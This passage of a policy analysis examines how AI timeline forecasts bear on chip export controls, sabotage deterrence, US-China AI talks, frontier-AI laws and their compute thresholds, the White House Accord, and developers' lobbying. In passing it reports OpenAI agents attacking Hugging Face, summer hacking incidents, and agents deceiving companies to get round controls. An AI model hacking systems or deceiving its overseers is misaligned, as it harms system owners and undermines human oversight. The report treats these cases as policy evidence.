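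The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. Preapproved organisations are exempt from the new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The data-centre rule doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. It also repeals the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might think the weights deserve more protection than the chips, because whoever steals the weights gets the finished model.

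The largest exception is the H200, which China can buy under licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

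The forecast date matters for chip export controls. Strict controls now could decide who builds superintelligence first if it arrives in 2028, because China will not have time to replace American chips. If it arrives in 2045, the same controls give China both a reason and enough time to build its own industry. Trump's suggestion would allow Blackwell sales from about late 2028, when Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist. An official who took that forecast seriously and believed that superintelligence would bring decisive power would find it hard to defend a plan based on the chips' age. The plan makes more sense if its main aim is to sell American technology while staying a generation ahead.

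Chip controls could also make a joint pause harder to agree. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. But the rule also pushes exporters to keep records of who uses large data centres, and inspectors would need the same information to check that countries were complying with a pause.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to discourage racing in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival approached decisive power, first with spies and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. If every country expects this,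 in their view, none has much reason to race. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In the worked example, a credible threat of sabotage would lower the chance that a lone racer gains decisive power. With control risks of 5% and 10%, cutting that chance from 50% to 10% changes the result from "always race" to "always pause", even without an agreement or a solution to the control problem.

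Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned of instability. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate, but a country that relies on sabotage has to strike first, before its rival's AI is finished. It would need to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argued in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Missing a breakthrough would make deterrence fail, and a false alarm could start a war over a harmless training run.

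Better algorithms make both mistakes more likely, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not a new training method. A government that expects superintelligence very soon also has less time to agree with its rivals on what would justify an attack. Threats of sabotage might still make governments more willing to accept inspections, because these would let each side prove it was not close to decisive power.

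### Plan A

The AI Futures Project relies much more on inspections. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan also keeps a form of deterrence called "mutually assured compute destruction".

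AI Futures calls the plan primarily a recommendation. Its 2040 date assumes a successful agreement, so it doesn't contradict the group's forecast that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. The group's members oppose racing even if the winner keeps control of its AI, because they think a handful of people, or one person, would then command the world's only army of superintelligences. In the worked example, they would score decisive power much lower than 60, at least for everyone outside that small group.

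Public research would make cheating easier to notice, but it would also give any country that cheated the best published methods to start from. Plan A therefore depends on inspectors being able to find hidden chips. It also requires companies to publish research they now guard closely, and Anthropic would not let METR publish much of the evidence on the pace of Anthropic's work. Kokotajlo became more optimistic after the employees' letter, but he stressed that his probabilities were guesses.

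### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have so far agreed on something much smaller. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Trump and Xi approved a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements, both printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely.

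An alert channel can reduce the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it less likely to accept a deal that preserves the American lead.

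On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Shared testing methods could help with the disagreement over danger, because Chinese and American officials who saw the same models misbehave in the same tests would be more likely to believe that both countries were in the second or third row of the table.

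Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described the agreement as being that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This second description is narrower, because a drone that picks its own target may not count as a major action. VOA reports that neither description appears in a written statement from the talks. China's state news agency said only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

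Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a strike or just clicked to approve what the software recommended. Inspectors could count chips far more easily, but the November understanding doesn't limit chips or training, and Bessent said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

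## How do forecasts bear on AI regulation?

A law on dangerous AI has to define which systems it covers, which is hard to do without some forecast of which systems will be dangerous. Legislators can impose duties now because they expect harm later, or they can set a trigger, so that duties begin only when a model reaches a certain size, passes a certain test or causes a certain harm. The main laws on frontier AI combine the two approaches. Legislators passed them before any model had caused a catastrophe, but most of the duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

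### Acting early or waiting for proof

A government that waits to regulate AI because forecasts differ by decades may lose the power to act, as Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window*. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Governments would therefore have to prevent such models from being trained, which they can do only while they know where the chips are.

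Barnett lists 15 ways to lose this power. He thinks algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, but that governments could still undo AI companies' political influence. He also expects no clear warning, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it.

The argument doesn't require anyone to think that disaster is likely. Let $p$ be the chance that a government will one day need to restrain AI, $q$ the chance that waiting costs it the ability, and $L$ the harm if it needs to act and can't. Preparing early is worth a cost $C$ if

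$$C<p\,q\,L.$$

If a harm has a 10% chance of happening without regulation, and regulating now rather than later has a 50% chance of preventing it, a government should be willing to pay up to 5% of the harm's cost to regulate now. The forecast date mostly affects the second probability. If dangerous models are 20 years away, waiting two years for better evidence makes preventing the harm only slightly less likely.

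Barnett wants governments to track chips, fund research into monitoring them, require developers to report capabilities and keep chip production in a few places. He thinks these steps would impose relatively little burden. That seems right for reporting, but he also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few very large companies.

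The usual reply is that early rules may regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and could be used for almost anything, so negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. They could do so fairly easily only because the Act had not yet passed. This objection is strong against detailed rules on how to build or test models, but weaker against tracking chips, which would help governments enforce many different policies. However, Barnett's eventual plan depends on limiting training compute, and his own evidence on algorithms suggests that any fixed limit would soon be too high.

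### What the thresholds assume

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer knows before training starts whether a law will apply, whereas a capability test can be run only once the model exists.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold based on other criteria, such as benchmark results and the number of users. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. One was GPT-4, whose training used an estimated $2\times10^{25}$ operations.

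California, New York and Illinois set their training-compute thresholds at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. If the training compute of the largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, it reaches the European threshold about 18 months before the states' threshold.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above $10^{25}$ operations, or that the Commission designates | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
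| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to California's, with a yearly independent audit and reports within 72 hours | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

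California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that they expected the most serious risks to come from "the very most advanced" systems and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law, so SB 53 partly relies on there being time to pass one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting AI development.

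The revenue threshold also rests on the assumption that a company able to build a dangerous model will already have large sales. That is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not be true of a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could cross the compute threshold without having to publish a safety framework or report on the risks of using its models internally. California would require a basic transparency report from it only when it released a model.

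New York's original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final definition of a frontier model, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, refers only to compute above $10^{26}$ operations.

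Illinois requires an annual audit, and neither California nor New York requires anything similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's findings.

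The state laws also contain triggers based on harm, which are set quite high. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's agents did not hurt anyone or do damage on that scale when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The law is meant to give early warning, but it might not require developers to report incidents like this one, which is among the clearest warnings so far.

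### When compute stops tracking capability

DeepSeek showed how a capable model can stay under the European threshold. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx 3.3\times10^{24}.$$

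DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which V3 beat on most common benchmarks. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to identify the model.

The problem gets worse as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous ability currently takes ten times as much training compute as a law's threshold, and the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year. The ability drops to the threshold after

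$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}\ \text{years.}$$

Barnett cites estimates of $g$ from 3 to 60. Legislators would have about two years to respond if $g$ is 3, and about seven months if it is 60.

Models can also gain ability after training by running longer on each problem. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute customers use to run the finished model. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ a lot in what they can do for a customer who pays for more computing time.

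A fixed threshold will also cover many models no longer at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators could be reading reports about hundreds of fairly ordinary models while a more efficient and more dangerous one stays below the threshold.

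Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a version of this objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same $10^{26}$ threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that a badly placed threshold does less damage when a law mainly requires developers to publish information, as SB 53 does. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, whereas an analysis by the California Legislature calls SB 53 "very light-touch".

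The laws differ in how quickly officials can correct their thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California's technology department must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, the first report with recommended updates is due on 1 January 2029. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will appear before then.

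Capability thresholds would avoid some of these problems, and the White House's June 2026 order uses one for its voluntary cyber testing. But someone has to choose the tests, and Barnett doubts that anyone can yet translate benchmark scores into levels of risk. A workable compromise might be to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. The EU's system comes closest to this.

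### Postponement in Brussels and delay in London

The EU has delayed a different part of its Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in the National Law Review.

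The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late and several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European firms. These reasons don't depend on AI progressing slowly. If anything, von der Leyen's expectation that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 was a reason to hurry, since employers will now have at least 16 more months to use much better systems before the duties begin. But the Commission left the duties for the most capable models in place, so the delay is weak evidence that it takes frontier risks less seriously.

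Britain has no comparable law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's "Artificial intelligence update" of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

Ministers have argued that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, since a medical regulator understands hospitals better than a new AI agency would. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had also delayed their AI bill to stay close to the Trump administration and avoid deterring AI companies. The argument for relying on existing regulators holds for a diagnostic tool but is weak for the loss of control in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, because no existing British regulator is responsible for a model that a company uses only internally. A week after the government's update, Parliament's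 Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed several times. In 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the risks of such models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state laws, and two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules".

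Altman has mostly moved his forecasts earlier over this period, so they don't explain why OpenAI went from supporting licences to opposing them. The July attack on Hugging Face probably influenced OpenAI's latest change of position more than the forecasts did. National rules could also benefit OpenAI commercially, because one federal law might replace several state ones.

In 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in the New York Times that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so a ten-year ban was far too long. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has based its position on a bill directly on a forecast. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

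Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which required fairly little change from the company because it already published a safety framework of the kind the law requires. It had given SB 1047 only qualified support, saying that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Developers also disagree about Europe's rules. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. That same month, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who doesn't believe in AGI, joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, although his company signed the code.

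OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic have also funded opposite sides of the debate over regulation. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Barnett expects companies to lobby harder against restraint as they grow, and thinks they may use their own AI to persuade the public. Anthropic's donation is a partial counterexample, though it was much smaller than the amount Leading the Future raised.

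The White House has tried to block state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list may lose some federal broadband money, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and Illinois still passed SB 315 seven months after the order.

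California and Illinois both let developers satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict, though Illinois also requires independent audits.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies and Trump's Super Intelligence Force set dates for each layer at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA.

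| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
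| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, but accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

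Critics can object that the Accord is unenforceable, since it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this self-policing with the June order on voluntary testing before release. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

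The Accord also leaves the standard of the audits to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, without the conflict-of-interest rules that Illinois has adopted. The timetable is also a bit odd, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

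The Accord still has some value despite these weaknesses. Zuckerberg, who had just implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, agreed to let outsiders check Meta's safeguards. California law could also make some of the Accord's promises enforceable, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A company that copied its Accord commitments into its framework could be fined for breaking them.

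Because the Accord has no compute threshold, better algorithms won't make it obsolete. But it also has no trigger for stronger measures, so its four layers stay the same whether the next model is slightly better than the last or able to build its own successor. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's board, which might then have to choose between delaying a model and falling behind a competitor.

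### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. By 4 December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races undecided (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). Trump has opposed binding rules, and told the New York Times after the election that he had "total veto power" but was open to working with Democrats on good ideas (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026).

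Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 28 to 30 House Republicans (about a sixth) and 11 Senate Republicans (a quarter) would have to join them, so the Senate would be harder to win. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need only four Republicans.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, thinks Congress could probably find 60 Senate votes for an AI bill but not yet enough votes to override a veto of a strong one. He sees more hope for measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft, tightening chip export controls and cracking down on smuggling. He is less sure about protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reports to Congress and "kill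 switches" for AI systems. Most of these measures would be useful under almost any forecast, which may be why they attract wide support. A limit on training would require many more legislators to expect dangerous AI soon.

Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence act. It used the 2026 act to require the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Wiblin suggests using the same method to fund the government's AI testing centre properly. Republican leaders also tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the 2026 act, but failed.

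The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. Committees could require company staff to testify under oath about unreleased models, computing power and unpublished safety tests. They could also ask Anthropic for the evidence it redacted from METR's report, although the company would probably want to provide it in private. The majority has other priorities besides AI. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* describes plans that are mostly about living costs, health care and investigations of Trump.

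Wiblin thinks a supermajority for strong rules would probably require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants people to draft the legislation now. Legislators could then act quickly after the incident, even if they hadn't agreed on a forecast beforehand. This plan would fail if the incident were the kind Barnett fears, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, because no law could then recall the copies.

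A more modest bill could turn the Accord into law, with a definition of the models it covers, rules for choosing auditors and penalties for ignoring them. The companies have already promised to follow the Accord without a law, so they would find it awkward to lobby against the bill. Trump could still veto it on the grounds that the voluntary version is working. By February, Congress should be able to see whether the companies met their first deadlines.

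## Do forecasts drive policy positions, and how accurate have they been?

Politicians and executives who cite a forecast in defence of a policy may favour the policy for other reasons. A company's interests could shape both what it predicts and what it wants from government, and someone who already favours a policy could look for a forecast that supports it.

### How to tell whether a forecast mattered

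Following one person or organisation over time is a better way to test whether forecasts drive policy positions than comparing people who hold different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions, because their values, options and tolerance for risk differ. If a forecast drives a position, the position should change after new evidence changes the forecast, and soften when the predicted date moves later. If interests drive both the forecast and the position, both should change when the interests do. If the forecast is only a justification, the position should come first and stay the same when the forecast changes.

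The reasons people gave at the time also help show whether forecasts drove their positions, though it is easy to give insincere reasons. Making sacrifices for a position is stronger evidence of sincerity, but people also make sacrifices for positions that have little to do with forecasts, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record of revising its forecasts. Its members moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their reasons for the updates included new METR data and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6.

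In November, METR's report on Anthropic persuaded Lifland, Halstead and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They announced the new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and wrote in the same post that, if it was right, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. But the group had already recommended an international slowdown in *AI 2040*, when it forecast later arrival dates, so the new forecast seems to have changed only how urgently its members want one.

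### Anthropic's turn towards a slower pace

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September. He already thought in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so a new forecast of when it will arrive can't explain the change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "now everything is happening faster" and that AI is surpassing people in one domain after another. The summer's hacking incidents had also given him new evidence about how hard AI is to control.

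He now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside companies. Regulators could block models that lacked adequate safeguards. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Anthropic has slowed some of its own work without waiting for a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. It is also testing a 14-day wait before researchers use a new model to develop the next one's capabilities. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

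Six weeks is a meaningful delay in a close race. If time horizons double every four months, or about 17.4 weeks, competitors' models would gain

$$2^{6/17.4}\approx 1.27,$$

or 27% longer tasks, in the meantime. In February the AI Futures Project put the gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months, so the delay could use up most of a lead. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can still improve its existing models in other ways.

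*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) emphasises Anthropic's interests. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company might well benefit from rules that slow everyone down and make its position harder to challenge. The November essay appeared 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to affect how much the company raised.

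This explains a call for industry-wide rules better than it explains a delay that applies only to Anthropic. Still, costly safety practices can help a company commercially. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of these practices. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

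The delay is fairly good evidence that Amodei believes progress has become dangerously fast. But he still rejects a full pause, mainly because he has long feared that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Evidence about the speed of progress seems to have changed how fast he wants to develop AI, but it doesn't seem to have changed that fear.

### The 2025 action plan

The White House asked for public comments before it wrote America's AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. Anthropic's submission included the forecast that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The company asked for national-security testing of models, stricter chip export controls, better security at AI laboratories, monitoring of AI's economic effects and 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027.

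The final plan includes testing, secure data centres, faster permits for power and construction, and research on how AI affects jobs. Anthropic said afterwards that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but other companies had also asked for faster permits. The plan also contains no date for powerful AI, and a government that expected AGI in 2050 could want all the same measures.

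Anthropic had less success with the requests that depended most on its forecast date. The plan has no 2027 target for electric power. In the same month, the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, a decision Anthropic criticised. OpenAI had argued for relief from state laws mainly by citing competition with China. It got a weaker measure that instructs federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding.

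Trump made AI dominance official policy in January 2025, before any of these submissions arrived. The final text is therefore better evidence that companies can influence a policy's details than that their forecasts changed its direction.

### Vance, legislators and *AI 2027*

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The scenario ends with either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

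Vance's documented policy on AI looks much the same before and after he read *AI 2027*, though he may have become more worried in private. He set it out in a speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared. Miles Brundage's *Emergency blog post* lists the speech's main themes as avoiding overregulation, emphasising AI's benefits and keeping American leadership. In September 2026 Vance was still praising cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation.

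Part of the explanation may be that *AI 2027* describes both a loss of control over AI and a race with China. Readers who already fear China can take it as a reason to speed up AI development, while those who fear losing control can take it as a reason to stop.

Closed briefings to legislators are even harder to assess than published scenarios. They may be persuasive, because a developer can show members of Congress what an unreleased model does. But outsiders can trace a vote to a briefing only if the legislator later names it as the reason. A legislator who heard an alarming forecast and then backed stricter rules might have planned to do so anyway.

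Public reactions are sometimes easier to interpret. On the night Amodei published his second essay, Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and promoted his bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". They already had the bill, so the essay did not prompt them to write it. Conservatives have not rallied to Amodei's proposals either. Terry (2026) describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative *National Review*.

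Amodei's objection to a ten-year ban on state AI laws depended on a forecast. But many of the senators who voted to remove the ban were also thinking about child safety and states' rights, and would probably have voted the same way even if they had expected AI to improve slowly. Von der Leyen used a forecast more as a justification, since she cited it to support a flexible budget that she could have defended without it.

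### Who gains from which forecast

Predicting short timelines helps a developer raise money and hire researchers who want to work on something historic. It also makes governments more likely to consult the developer about new rules. But predicting superintelligence within two years can hurt the developer by giving legislators a reason to restrict it and employees a reason to leave.

Governments also have mixed incentives. Long timelines let ministers postpone spending on displaced workers and avoid a fight with popular companies. Talk of a race helps defence ministries get larger budgets and builders get faster permits, however far away AGI is. Testing institutes look more important if dangerous models seem close.

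Outside forecasters also have incentives to favour particular forecasts. Predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon attracts readers and donors, and well-known sceptics get invitations because of their scepticism.

One company can also benefit from different estimates in different documents. A low estimate of how much AI helped Anthropic's staff supported the reassuring conclusion of its February 2026 risk report, but investors would have preferred a high one. METR thought the staff survey behind the report's argument was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed it.

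Jensen Huang's interests are easier to see. He opposed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported it, according to The Indian Express. Huang sells chips to the companies that would slow down. The developers had less to lose by supporting the call, because a slowdown that applied to all of them would leave their relative positions much the same. These incentives are a reason to check for bias, but they don't establish whether Huang or Amodei is right about a slowdown.

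### The record so far

Some past forecasts have now come due. The table gives their outcomes as of early December 2026.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, AI experts 8.6% | 2025 | Happened in July 2025; both groups gave it too low a chance |
| 2024 | Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single person next year | 2025 | Mostly false |
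| Early 2025 | Surveyed forecasters: the best model scores 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 81%, so too high |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it in twelve | September 2025 and March 2026 | Missed for software in general; Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Window open, cannot be scored yet |
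| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: milestones for 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, as graded by its authors |
| August 2025 | Krishnan: events have effectively disproved imminent AGI | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's target: an AI research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements; no outside confirmation |
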